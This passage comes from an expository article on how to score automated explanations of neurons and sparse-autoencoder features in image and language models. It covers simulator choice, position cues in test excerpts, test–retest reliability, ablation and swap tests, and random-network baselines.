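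Combining ratings this way cut the ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together with the guided sampling, it made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper, according to *Beyond Top Activations*. The main study used 180 images and three raters for each explanation. Each rating cost $0.004, so evaluating an explanation cost 180 × 3 × $0.004 = $2.16. The study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $2,160. Uniform sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

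### What people found when they judged the explanations

The 1,000 pairs came from five explanation methods, each applied to 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B-16, an image classifier with the transformer design that language models also use. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are simpler methods that choose a concept from a list. The table shows the average correlations with the two choices of π:

| Method | ResNet-50, π from SigLIP | ResNet-50, π = 0.05 | ViT-B-16, π from SigLIP | ViT-B-16, π = 0.05 |
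|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method, came first in every column, with an average of about 0.2 when π came from SigLIP. The size of its lead depends on π. With π fixed at 0.05, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network. SigLIP also helped produce the winning explanations, so using it again to interpret the ratings could favour them. But noise in the labels lowers correlations, and SigLIP's estimates reduced the expected error from around 25% to around 20% in the validation test, so some of the increase is probably real.

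A test without raters gives the ranking some support. The researchers used explanations to pick neurons that might recognise classes the network had not trained on, then measured how well those neurons recognised them. Linear Explanations picked the best neurons on all three datasets, though on one its AUC was 0.727 against 0.726 for CLIP-Dissect.

These averages are not comparable to the much higher scores, above 0.8, in the original study. Those scores came from language-model neurons chosen for their high scores, on tests with many strong activations. The human study drew its neurons at random and estimated the correlation over the whole dataset. The same explanation can score 1 on one kind of test and 0.45 on the other, as in the "stop" unit example.

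Even over the whole dataset, explanations for several neurons in ViT-B-16 had correlations above 0.5, including one for a neuron that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. The researchers found no very high scores in ResNet-50, where one neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates. They suspect that ResNet-50's neurons are active on too many images, and have too many meanings, for a single concept to describe them well.

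## How much of the score is due to the explanation

Better sampling gives a better estimate of the correlation between a unit's activations and the simulator's predictions. But that correlation depends on the simulator, the unit and the test passages as well as the explanation. A low score can therefore come from a bad explanation, a weak simulator or a unit that no short text describes well.

### Weak simulators and private codes

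Let *c*\* be the predictions that an ideal reader would make from the explanation. Suppose the simulator predicts *c* = *c*\* + *e*, where the errors *e* are unrelated to both *c*\* and the true activations *a*. The errors don't change the covariance with *a*, but they make the predictions vary more, so

corr(*a*, *c*) = corr(*a*, *c*\*) · corr(*c*\*, *c*).

An explanation that would earn 0.8 with an ideal reader gets 0.4 if the simulator's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with that reader's. The ranking of explanations wouldn't change if every score shrank by the same factor. But a simulator may handle "the word 'stop'" better than "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", which would raise the score of a simple wrong explanation relative to that of a more complicated right one.

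*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compares several simulators on the same 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using the same GPT-4 explanations and passages. Laya is a pair of small open models that, like Jev, choose among fixed answer options.

| Simulator | Mean correlation |
|---|---:|
| Jev, ten levels | 0.197 |
| Jev, four levels | 0.191 |
| GPT-4, predictions published in 2023 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.125 |
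| Laya, multilingual version | 0.012 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.000 |

A researcher who had tried only Laya might have concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worthless. The form of the question also affects the score. On another test set, Jev's score fell from 0.50 to 0.34 when the questions gave only a token's position and not its text.

Atkinson and Feucht report that in the original study, larger simulators did better but still fell short of human performance. The low average scores of 2023 therefore probably understate how much a person could have predicted from the same explanations. The table above doesn't show by how much, because it includes no current frontier model.

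A bad explanation can also score well if its wording helps the simulator predict the neuron's activations in a way people can't understand. The risk grows if researchers generate many explanations and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the explainer to score higher, because both practices favor any wording that raises the score, whether or not people can understand it.

People preferred the higher-scoring explanations, so codes that only GPT-4 understands probably weren't common in the original study. This is weaker evidence about any single explanation, and people may like an explanation because it sounds clear. Comparing simulators is a more direct check. Jev predicted activations from GPT-4's explanations slightly better than GPT-4 did, so most of the useful content can't be in such a code.

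A low score could also mean that the unit is too complex for a short description. Researchers can rule this out by testing a method on artificial units whose correct description they know. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of Summarize and Score (SASC), a method for explaining any function that turns text into a number. SASC recovered 88% of the known descriptions, and about 67% when the researchers restricted the text available to it or added a lot of noise to the function's output. Its failures can't be due to the lack of a short description, because every function had one. For a real neuron, researchers can only try other simulators and explanations. If none of them raises the score, the neuron is probably hard to describe, but someone may later find a better description.

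### The right passage or the right token

High scores are ambiguous for another reason. On a test made of separate passages, a simulator earns credit both for predicting which passages contain activity and for predicting which tokens in them are active. To separate the two, write *a*ₛₜ for the activation on token *t* of passage *s*, and āₛ for the average activation in that passage. Each deviation from the overall average has two parts:

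*a*ₛₜ − ā = (*a*ₛₜ − āₛ) + (āₛ − ā).

The predictions split in the same way. Now multiply the two splits and add up the products over all tokens. The mixed products cancel, because deviations from a passage's own average sum to zero within that passage. This leaves

Σ(*a*ₛₜ − ā)(*c*ₛₜ − c̄) = Σ(*a*ₛₜ − āₛ)(*c*ₛₜ − c̄ₛ) + Σ(āₛ − ā)(c̄ₛ − c̄).

Let η² be the share of the activations' variance that lies between passages, and let θ² be the same share for the predictions. Let *r*_w be the correlation of the deviations within passages, and *r*_b the correlation of the passage averages, with longer passages counting for more. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

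*r* = *r*_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − θ²) + *r*_b · η · θ.

For example, two three-token passages might have true activations of (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A simulator that detects the right topic but not which token activates the neuron might predict (3, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 0). Its predictions don't vary within a passage, so θ = 1 and the first term is zero. A fifth of the activations' variance lies between the passages, so η = √0.2 and the simulator still scores 0.45.

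Any prediction that is constant within each passage scores at most η. How high that is depends on the unit. In a test with five active and five silent passages of 64 tokens, suppose the unit has an activation of 1 on *k* tokens of every active passage and 0 elsewhere. Then

η = √[*k* / (128 − *k*)].

Without token-level predictions, the score is only 0.09 for a unit that is active on one token per passage, but it rises to 0.29 with ten active tokens and 0.58 with 32. It is therefore much easier to score well this way on units that respond to a topic throughout a passage than on units that respond to a single word.

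For the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* gives an average η of 0.288. The table compares this with predictions that do and don't use an explanation:

| Prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---:|
| Each passage's true average activation | 0.288 |
| 1 throughout the first five passages, 0 in the rest | 0.227 |
| Jev, with GPT-4's explanation of the neuron | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, with the same explanation | 0.160 |
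| Jev, with a shuffled explanation | 0.017 |

A shuffled explanation is one that belongs to a different neuron. The top row is an oracle that uses the true activations, so nobody could apply it in a real test. The rule in the second row needs no activations, and it beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. It works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first.

This result means that a score of about 0.2 on this test, taken alone, is no evidence of skill at predicting tokens. It doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored the explanations, because GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages and so couldn't have used the rule. The rule was also chosen after the fact, as its author notes.

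Correlations within passages give separate evidence of such skill. Within passages, GPT-4's predictions have an average correlation of 0.143 with the true activations, and Jev's have 0.165. Putting GPT-4's averages into the formula gives about 0.13 for the part within passages and 0.02 for the part between them. These figures are rough because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. But even if the part between passages were twice as large, most of GPT-4's score would come from predicting activations within passages.

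Credit for finding the right passages is sometimes deserved. A simulator that is given the explanation "units of distance" and predicts more activity in a passage about hiking has used the explanation. Shuffling the explanations is a better way to measure how much of the score is due to them. Jev's score falls from 0.197 to 0.017 when they are shuffled, so nearly all of it depends on having the right explanation.

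Splitting the score can still change how we read a comparison between simulators. Jev leads GPT-4 by 0.037, but 0.027 of that lead comes from the between-passage part of the score and only 0.010 from the within-passage part. Someone who wants a simulator that finds the right token within a passage therefore has much less reason to prefer Jev than the overall scores suggest.

### Excerpts that give away the answer

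A token's position in a passage can also reveal whether it is active. Neuronpedia stores 17-token excerpts cut from around the point where a feature is most active. In a random sample of 500 features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, the strongest activation fell on the middle token in 91% of the active excerpts. A rule that predicts 1 on the middle token and 0 elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.73 on these excerpts. Jev, which read the explanations, averaged 0.48 on 49 features from the same SAE.

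The preprint also describes a small language model trained to predict the active tokens in such excerpts. With explanations, it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen in training. An identical model that never received an explanation scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On ordinary passages, the model with explanations scored 0.193.

Fuzzing has a related weakness. Excerpts that don't activate the feature had more marks on average than those that do (3.6 against 1.9), so a rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the explanations. A rule that checks whether the middle token is marked reached 0.979. The second figure is less certain, because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks and the author had to rebuild them from the software's code. If the marks in the inactive excerpts were in random positions, the second rule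 would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. Detection has no marks, so neither rule applies to it.

EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, no longer centres excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive excerpts. When the author built test sets with delphi's code, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature were also in the set meant for the explainer. An explanation can therefore gain credit for fitting the examples it was based on.

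To remove the position cue, the author took passages of 64 tokens from ordinary web text. For each of the 49 features, five passages contained an active token at a random position, and the other five were random passages. The simulators had to rely on the explanations much more:

| Prediction on the web passages | Mean correlation |
|---|---:|
| Jev, correct explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
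| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Each passage's true average activation | 0.166 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |

The part within passages contributes 0.285 of Jev's 0.331. This is good evidence that explanations of SAE features can guide token-by-token predictions. It isn't an estimate of the correlation over all text, since half of the passages were chosen because the feature was active in them.

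Jev scored lower on the web passages than on Neuronpedia's excerpts for 44 of the 49 features. The position cue may not be the only reason, because the passages were also longer and a larger share of them were random. Inflation would do little harm if it were equal for every feature, and the preprint found no clear evidence that the ranking changed. Jev's scores on the passages and on the excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73, higher than the 0.51 between Jev's scores on the excerpts and those of the middle-token rule.

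The test for changes in ranking was not very sensitive. On artificial scores, made by mixing the position cue with the scores from web text, it detected the cue every time only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.7. It could easily have missed a smaller distortion, and it covered only one simulator and one SAE.

### Repeating the same test

If a score is about the explanation, it should stay roughly the same when someone repeats the test with different passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examines this for SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It measures reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

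ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. The ICC is 1 if each feature always gets the same score and different features get different ones. It is 0.5 if a feature's repeated scores vary as much as features differ from one another. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor.

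They changed one part of the procedure at a time. For a new draw, they chose 10 texts at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly and had a language model write a new explanation. They also switched between four collections of text, replaced the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), or reworded an explanation while keeping the test texts the same. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they tested purity. To measure it, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the explanation. Purity is high if the texts that express the explanation are also those on which the feature is most active.

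Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

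Rewording an explanation hardly changes its simulation score. This is further evidence against a private code, because rewording would probably break one. Gemini Flash both reworded the explanations and acted as the simulator, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) was still 0.80 when GPT-4o-mini did the rewording.

Simulation scores are no longer reliable when the draw changes. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would. One Pythia-160M feature had nearly the same explanation on all five draws (algebraic equations and variable assignments), but its scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

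A ratio of variances can't be negative, but an estimate of one can. The negative estimates here probably come from something that affected all features at once. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another, and the five draws rank in exactly the same order by average score on Apertus-8B. Independent random choices for each feature would have almost evened out over more than 150 features, so a shared random seed or the order of texts in the prompt may be responsible. The ICC for draws counts such a shared shift as noise within each feature. A rough correction based on the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B, which are still very poor.

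A change of dataset is harder to interpret, because a feature may really respond to different things in Wikipedia and in computer code. Bills and colleagues had warned that even high-scoring explanations could fail on text unlike the test text. But the lists of the ten best features also differed between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text.

Stable scores can also be hard to interpret. One Apertus-8B feature got a different explanation on each of four collections: headings, physical properties, the attribution of statements, and assembly language. All four explanations scored between 0.68 and 0.82. Each may be right for its own collection, or the test may have been so easy that almost any explanation would pass. Scoring each explanation on the other three collections would help distinguish these possibilities.

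### Is Pearson correlation to blame?

Most of the instability seems to come from the small test sets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes simulation as predicting activations token by token, but with its printed prompt the simulator gives only one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt on ten texts, each score is a correlation over ten pairs of numbers. For roughly bell-shaped data with a true correlation of 0.5, 95% of samples of ten pairs would have a correlation between about −0.19 and 0.86. The algebra feature's scores all fall within that range.

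The results for the other metrics also support this. Purity isn't a correlation, yet it does just as badly on new draws. Simulation uses Pearson correlation in every row of the table, including the wording row, where the test texts stay the same and the ICC is about 0.9.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* also found far better reliability with larger tests, using hundreds of tokens per feature and holding the explanation fixed. Splitting the test sets in half gave reliabilities of about 0.9 for the ranking of features. Ranking different explanations of the same feature was much less reliable. Most of the 49 features had only two explanations to choose from, but the best-scoring explanation still differed between two halves of the same test set for 25% to 31% of the features. A test large enough to show which features have good explanations may therefore be too small to choose between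 explanations of the same feature.

Pearson correlation is partly responsible for the results on new draws. If every test text is among a feature's 100 strongest, the simulator has to predict small differences in strength, and an explanation like "algebraic equations" gives no information about them. Detection in the same study included ten random texts, so its judge had an easier task. Having to predict such small differences may be why the simulation score averaged only 0.19 over the Pythia-160M draws, compared with between 0.57 and 0.76 in the other experiments.

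The average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on all five draws, but detection's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because features' scores differed too little to rank them reliably. Fuzzing averaged about 0.55 in this study, where 0.5 is chance. That left little difference between features to measure, so fuzzing's low ICCs may reflect this set-up more than the method in general.

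The instability matters most for comparisons between SAEs. One analysis estimated how much of the variance in simulation scores was due to the draw, the text collection, the explainer, the wording and the type of SAE. The draw accounted for about half of the variance and the type of SAE for 2% to 3%, though the researchers caution that these shares are approximate. A small difference between two SAEs on a single draw is therefore poor evidence that one is more interpretable.

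### Controls to report with a score

The easiest control is a shuffled explanation. The researcher gives the simulator another unit's explanation for the same passages and reports both scores. Random shuffling is a lenient test because the two explanations may be unrelated, such as "legal terms" and "positions in American football". Using the explanation of a unit with a related meaning, such as "financial terms", would show whether the score depends on the explanation's details.

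Researchers should also compare the score with that of the best rule that uses no explanation, such as always picking the middle token. They should choose the candidate rules in advance and apply the same one to every unit. On the web passages, the best single position for all features scored 0.015, but using the true activations to pick the best position for each feature raised this to 0.171.

If the test consists of separate passages, the researcher should report how much of the score comes from variation within passages rather than between them. This takes no extra calls to the simulator, because both parts can be computed from the same two lists of numbers.

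An explanation can be too broad even when these checks show that its score is due to the explanation. For the invented "stop" unit, the overly broad explanation "the word 'stop'" usually scores 1 on the ten-passage test. A shuffled explanation would score close to 0, marking the five active passages would score 0.09, and nearly all of the explanation's score would come from within passages.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the test on new passages with the same explanation, and then with newly written explanations, to see which of the two causes more of the variation. Averaging over *K* independent draws raises the reliability from ICC to

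*K* · ICC / [1 + (*K* − 1) · ICC].

If the ICC is 0.5, three draws are enough to raise it to 0.75, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* counts as good. With the corrected value of 0.12 for Pythia-160M, reaching 0.75 would take 22 draws, so using a larger test set is likely to be more efficient.

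## What a high correlation does not show about the model

Even if an explanation's high correlation passes all these controls, it is direct evidence only that the explanation predicts when the unit is active. It does not show that the model uses the unit to handle the concept in the explanation, or that the model learned to do so in training. For the invented distance neuron, a high score would not show that the neuron is necessary for GPT-2 XL to convert miles into kilometres, or that an untrained network would lack such a neuron.

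### Same activations, different effects

Two units in a network can always have the same activation even if later layers use only one of them. Any explanation then gets the same correlation for both units, but switching off the unused one does not change the network's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of this kind and prove a general version in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

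Let *x* be a layer's activation vector and *F*(*x*) an output of the network, such as the log-probability of an answer. On the available texts, *x* varies only in certain directions. Pick a vector ζ at right angles to all of them, take one observed vector *x*₁, and define a second network by

*F*′(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *x*₁).

On every available text the added term is zero, so the two networks have the same activations and the same outputs. If a researcher adds a vector *u* to the activations, the second network's output changes by an extra ζ · *u*. Unless *u* lies entirely within the observed directions, this extra change can have any size and either sign. A correlation score can't reveal this difference because it depends only on the true activations and the simulator's predictions, which are the same for both networks.

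Someone who has the network can still measure the effect. Guo and colleagues estimated it from the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation. They compared this with a linear regression of the output on a feature's activation, using SAEs for four language models. When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where the output changed, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression was at a disadvantage because it used only the last token of each prompt, and many features were active only on earlier tokens. The experiment also doesn't test correlation scoring directly, because the regression related activations to the model's answers, while correlation scoring relates them to a simulator's predictions.

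### Ablation scoring

Ablation scoring brings the network's output into the evaluation of an explanation. It has four steps:

1. Run the subject model on a text *x* and record its probabilities for the next token at every position. Call these *m*(*x*).
2. Run it again with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions *s*(*x*), which gives *m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)).
3. Run it a third time with the neuron fixed at its average activation μ, which gives *m*(*x*, *n* = μ).
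4. Measure how far the outputs of the second and third runs are from the original ones, and average over positions and texts.

Written out in full, the formula from Atkinson and Feucht is

ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)), *m*(*x*))] / E[JSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = μ), *m*(*x*))],

where E is the average over texts. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with midpoint *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) equals ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), which is zero only if *P* and *Q* are the same. If the predictions cause an average divergence of 0.002 and the constant μ causes 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Predictions that disturb the output more than the constant does get a negative score.

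Ablation scoring takes more compute than correlation because it requires extra runs of the model. A single run of GPT-2 XL on a text gives the true activations of all 307,200 neurons, which is all that correlation requires from the model. Ablation scoring adds two runs for every neuron on every text. With ten excerpts per neuron, that is about six million runs, on top of the simulator's work. Bills and colleagues therefore mostly used correlation as a proxy.

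A rough calculation shows why the two scores should often agree. For a small change in the neuron's activation on token *i*, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If *w*ᵢ is the output's sensitivity on that token, and we ignore interactions between changes on different tokens, then

ablation score ≈ 1 − Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − ā)².

With equal weights, this is the unscaled *R*² from earlier, which equals *r*² when the predictions are well calibrated. Ablation scoring therefore resembles variance explained, except that errors count for more where the output depends more on the neuron.

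For a single unit, the weights can change the ablation score a lot. The explanation "cat" for the invented cat-and-water unit has a correlation of 0.96. Suppose the simulator predicts the correct activation, 3, on cats and 0 elsewhere. If the output is equally sensitive on all tokens, the ablation score is about 0.93. If it is 20 times as sensitive on water tokens, the score is 1 − 800/1340 ≈ 0.40.

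Correlation and ablation scores can agree well across many neurons and still disagree for a single neuron. Even if the two scores had a correlation of 0.8 over all neurons, the ablation scores of neurons with the same correlation score would typically have a standard deviation 60% as large as that of ablation scores in general (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). That much agreement may be enough for comparing two explanation methods over thousands of neurons, but not for deciding whether to trust one label.

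An ablation score is a ratio, so it can be close to 1 even for a neuron that hardly affects the output. Researchers should therefore also report the divergence under the average activation. A high score doesn't show what the neuron does, either. If the explanation "activates on periods" gives perfect predictions of the neuron's activations, the score is 1 whether the neuron makes a capital letter more likely or helps count sentences.

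### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

A more demanding test is whether a neuron carries the specific information that its explanation names. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with the prompt "The year after Y is". The researcher runs the model with 2000 as Y and saves the neuron's activation, then inserts that activation while running the model with 2023 as Y. If the neuron alone carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

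The study applied this kind of swap to GPT-2 XL with two tasks for each of six concepts. About 80,000 of the original study's explanations, or 27%, involve these concepts. The last column below shows each concept's share multiplied by the 6,400 neurons in a layer.

| Concept | Tasks | Share of explanations | Average number per layer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Numbers | Convert units; compare two numbers | 13% | 832 |
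| Verbs | Choose a tense; tell transitive from intransitive verbs | 9% | 576 |
| Locations | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city | 4% | 256 |
| Names of people | Choose a pronoun; recall which office someone held | 1% | 64 |
| Time expressions | Choose a tense; name the next day | 0.3% | 19 |
| Plural endings | Make the verb agree; make the pronoun agree | 0.1% | 6 |

For each task, the researchers checked that the model answered correctly without a swap, and then tested 256 pairs of prompts. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's explanation score, by how much more active each neuron was on the concept's tokens than on other tokens in the test prompts, and at random. They swapped the top 1% of each ranking together, then larger groups up to the whole set, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

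On most tasks, choosing which neurons to edit by their high explanation scores worked no better than choosing at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there, ranking neurons by their activity on the concept's tokens worked far better.

The explanation scores in this test are correlations, so the result is direct evidence about how well correlation indicates what the model uses. The evidence is weaker for rare concepts. The smallest group, 1% of a layer, contains 64 neurons, but an average layer has only about six neurons with explanations that mention plurals, so most of the group must be other neurons, however good those six explanations are. A shortage of explanations can't explain the result for verbs, which have hundreds per layer.

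The success of the ranking by activity also shows that activations can help locate the neurons that matter. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking, about 1,280, accounted for 80% of the effect. But this ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, while the explanation scores came from ten excerpts of ordinary text.

The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. Defenders of neuron explanations can reply that hundreds of neurons may together carry a concept. If 500 neurons each contribute a small part of the evidence for "2001", swapping one of them will rarely change the most likely answer. A test that measured small changes in the answer's probability might detect that neuron's contribution.

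I think the reply rebuts the claim that the neuron does nothing, but it also requires giving up the claim that the model stores the year in this neuron. The researchers themselves conclude that individual neurons are probably the wrong unit for studying causal effects.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

If an explanation of a unit's inputs can't reveal its effect, researchers can explain the effect separately. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model favour the concept of war. Together, the descriptions of its inputs and its effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

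"Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions" compared three ways of writing descriptions for about 12,000 neurons and SAE features in four language models. The usual method shows the explainer the inputs that activate a unit most. VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and shows the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest results. TokenChange amplifies the unit on 32 short random texts and shows the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

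The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the subject model wrote three sets of texts, one while the researchers amplified the unit and one while they amplified each of two random units. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

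The usual method scored higher on the input test and the output-based methods scored higher on the output test, often by as much as 15% to 30%. Combining all three methods worked better on both tests than using any one alone, with one exception.

That exception is the most relevant result for correlation. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the research group Transluce wrote several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. These descriptions beat all others on the input test, but the output-based ones did better on the output test. Neither test uses correlation, but choosing descriptions by how well they predict activations did not produce the best descriptions of how the neurons affect the model's output.

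### Do more interpretable features steer better?

Steering means amplifying a unit to push a model's text towards a concept, and SAE features are commonly used for it. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and tested whether the more interpretable ones steered better. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model predicted whether a passage would activate a feature, which is a form of detection, not a correlation. To measure steering, they had a language model rate the resulting text for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency.

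The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall coefficient of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This coefficient is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The coefficient was highest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token.

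The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. This improved steering by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. The gain from selection was almost unrelated to an SAE's interpretability (the coefficient was −0.07, with an interval that includes zero).

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features, but a percentage gain is a poor measure of final performance. For example, an SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.50 gains only 150%, even though the second steers better both before and after selection. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether features with high interpretability scores steer better than features with low scores from the same SAE.

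### High scores from untrained networks

An explanation can also be accurate for a unit that reflects no learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. They kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) in some copies and randomised them in others. They then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE.

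The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores at every layer tested. A control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector scored close to chance. The study used fuzzing and measured AUC, partly because correlation takes a lot of compute and earlier work had found that fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores. Fuzzing can reveal answers through the number and position of the marks, but a judge that relied on these cues should have scored well on the control too.

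The control suggests why random networks score so well. In an ordinary random network, a given token always starts as the same vector, and random layers can still keep different tokens distinct. An SAE can therefore learn a feature active only on "miles". The explanation "the word 'miles'" is correct, and if the activation is the same each time, its correlation is 1. That score shows that the explanation predicts the feature's activations, but it is not evidence of something the network learned.

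Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature is active on only one token, and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random models. But high entropy alone doesn't mean a feature is abstract, since the control had high entropy throughout.

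The gap in scores between trained and random versions also varies from model to model. Random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a clear difference for a one-layer model. Researchers therefore need to run the random baseline on the model they are studying.

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained network but fixes part of the SAE, either the features' directions or their activation patterns, at random values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They also did about as well at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), so adding a test that intervenes on the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

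Some scores separate trained from untrained SAEs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several scores on features of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Scores that match features to labelled concepts dropped sharply when the SAE was untrained or the activations were random. Another score, CKNNA, however, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

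### Unfamiliar text

Even the claim that an explanation predicts a unit's activations holds only for text similar to the test text. Bills and colleagues warned that an explanation may not hold for other text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

An explanation's correlation can fall when the text changes, even if the neuron and the explanation stay the same. In the audit of highly rated explanations, GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron also responded consistently to names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it failed to respond to some days of the week, including ones without "on" before them. The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect. In news reports, where "on Wednesday" is common, the explanation might have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9. For a rare unit with equal activations,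 this gives a correlation of about 0.85. In posts about social media, precision might be 0.4 and recall 0.1, giving a correlation of 0.2. A larger sample of news would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

A unit that is silent throughout a test set may be active on other inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activated supposedly "dead" features in SAEs for Gemma-2. Nobody had previously identified an input that activated these features.

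This limits one of the main hopes for neuron explanations. OpenAI wants to use them to detect problems such as dishonesty, but ordinary web text may contain few situations like those in which a model would deceive its users. A researcher who wants to rely on an explanation in such situations has to test it on text from them. She can also write passages for which rival explanations give different predictions. For the days-of-the-week neuron, passages with "Wednesday" but no "on", and passages with "on Facebook", would quickly distinguish the two explanations, even if both kinds were rare in the original test set.

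## Is one fixed metric too rigid?

A default score is the one a researcher reports unless there is a good reason to use another for the task. If correlation is the default, researchers can still report other scores, and they need not train explainers to maximise correlation.

Some evidence weighs against using the correlation score as a training target. The research group Transluce fine-tuned a small language model on the neuron descriptions with the best simulation scores. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared that model's descriptions with their own. Transluce's did slightly better on one measure and clearly worse on two others, which Puri and colleagues attribute to the training. But they had used the same measures to help refine their own prompts. Since each explainer did best on the kind of score used to develop it, an explainer needs at least one test that wasn't used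 in its development.

Most complaints about rigidity concern correlation as the only score, but some of them also count against it as a default.

### One number for two kinds of error

A correlation of 0.6 can mean that an explanation is too broad or that it is too narrow. FADE instead gives each explanation four scores:

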